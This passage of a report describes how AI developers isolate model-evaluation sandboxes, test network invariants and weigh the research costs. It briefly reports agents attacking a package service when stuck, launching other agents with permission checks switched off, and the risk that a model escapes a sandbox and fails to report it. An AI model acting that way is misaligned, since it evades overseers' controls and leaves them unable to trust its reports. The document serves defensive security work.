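Anthropic began a similar effort in April 2026. It set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating, and retired some shared services. It admitted that its cyber evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had acknowledged errors in its security processes and said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

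In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar listed "which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach" among the questions it said Anthropic had not fully answered.

### Checking that the barriers still hold

A security invariant is a statement about a system that should always be true, such as "no evaluation workload can reach the internet". The developer has to define its terms before testing it. An evaluation workload might mean any container that runs a model under test or code that the model wrote. "Reach" has to include indirect routes. On 9 July, a test that tried only a direct connection from OpenAI's sandbox would have passed, because the outbound controls blocked such connections.

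A live test can start a harmless evaluation container and have it try to contact a server that the developer owns outside the network, both directly and through every service the container may use. The server records whatever arrives, and the test passes if nothing from the container does. A machine with permission to connect should contact the server at the same time to confirm that it is working. Otherwise, the test could pass only because the server was broken.

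This test cannot find a route that depends on an unknown flaw. The developer can cover that case with a stricter invariant: no service that an evaluation workload can reach may reach the internet. Software can check this from the network rules without knowing about any flaws. OpenAI's arrangement would have failed this check on the first day because the package service had internet access. The drawback is that a separate machine must copy approved packages in, and researchers have to wait for new ones.

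A passed test applies only to the system as it was at that moment. OpenAI blames accidental gaps on human error, engineers not realising that a system matters for security, and seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. Suppose that on Monday one team lets evaluation containers send logs to a logging service, and on Thursday another team gives that service internet access so that it can send alerts to a vendor. Each change looks reasonable to its reviewer, but together they break the invariant.

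If a cluster changes five times a day and each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the invariant, the chance of at least one break is about 14% after a month and 84% after a year. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but it illustrates why a yearly test is of little use here. The developer should repeat the test after every change and also at regular intervals, since an intruder who alters the network won't go through the change process. When a test fails, the scheduler can block new evaluations until somebody fixes the problem.

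OpenAI wants AI agents to do much of this checking by trying to break the invariants. It is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in software, supporting services and configuration. The first assessments are going through its existing red-team process, with more autonomous and continuous testing to follow. It is also adding automated probers that regularly test whether controls work. An agent may find a combination of settings that no fixed script would try. But if it finds nothing, that is weaker evidence than a direct check of the network rules, because the agent may not have tried the right route.

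For cyber evaluations, Anthropic asks its partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, and says it follows the same practices internally. The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then, under close human supervision, tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The check should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. A model might escape and fail to report it, so evaluators should use independent records to determine the result.

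### The cost to research

The usual objection is that strict isolation slows research and encourages people to find ways round it. Thiergart argued much the same about compartmentalisation, and Anthropic's experience gives the argument some support. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety and security goals, that after early discussions it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It has not published the measurements, but it plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

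The effort of building defences is better documented. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. This record does not measure how much slower a researcher works once the defences are in place.

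Weak isolation can also delay research. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and with models derived from it. No developer has published enough data to compare interruptions like this with the daily delays of working on a strictly isolated cluster.

There is some evidence that people work around checks that interrupt them. Anthropic's employees approve many agent commands automatically, and old instructions led one of its agents to launch others with permission checks switched off. Neither case shows that stricter isolation would lead to more workarounds.

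AI agents also look for workarounds. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which referred it to files on Google Drive even though it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the package service, without success. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable before running it.

Developers can reduce the temptation to bypass the controls by making the approved route quick. A researcher who can get a new package within an hour has little reason to bring it in another way. Developers can also reserve the strictest isolation for code that no person has reviewed, as OpenAI plans to do, so that a researcher plotting last week's results need not work under the same limits as an agent that writes exploits.
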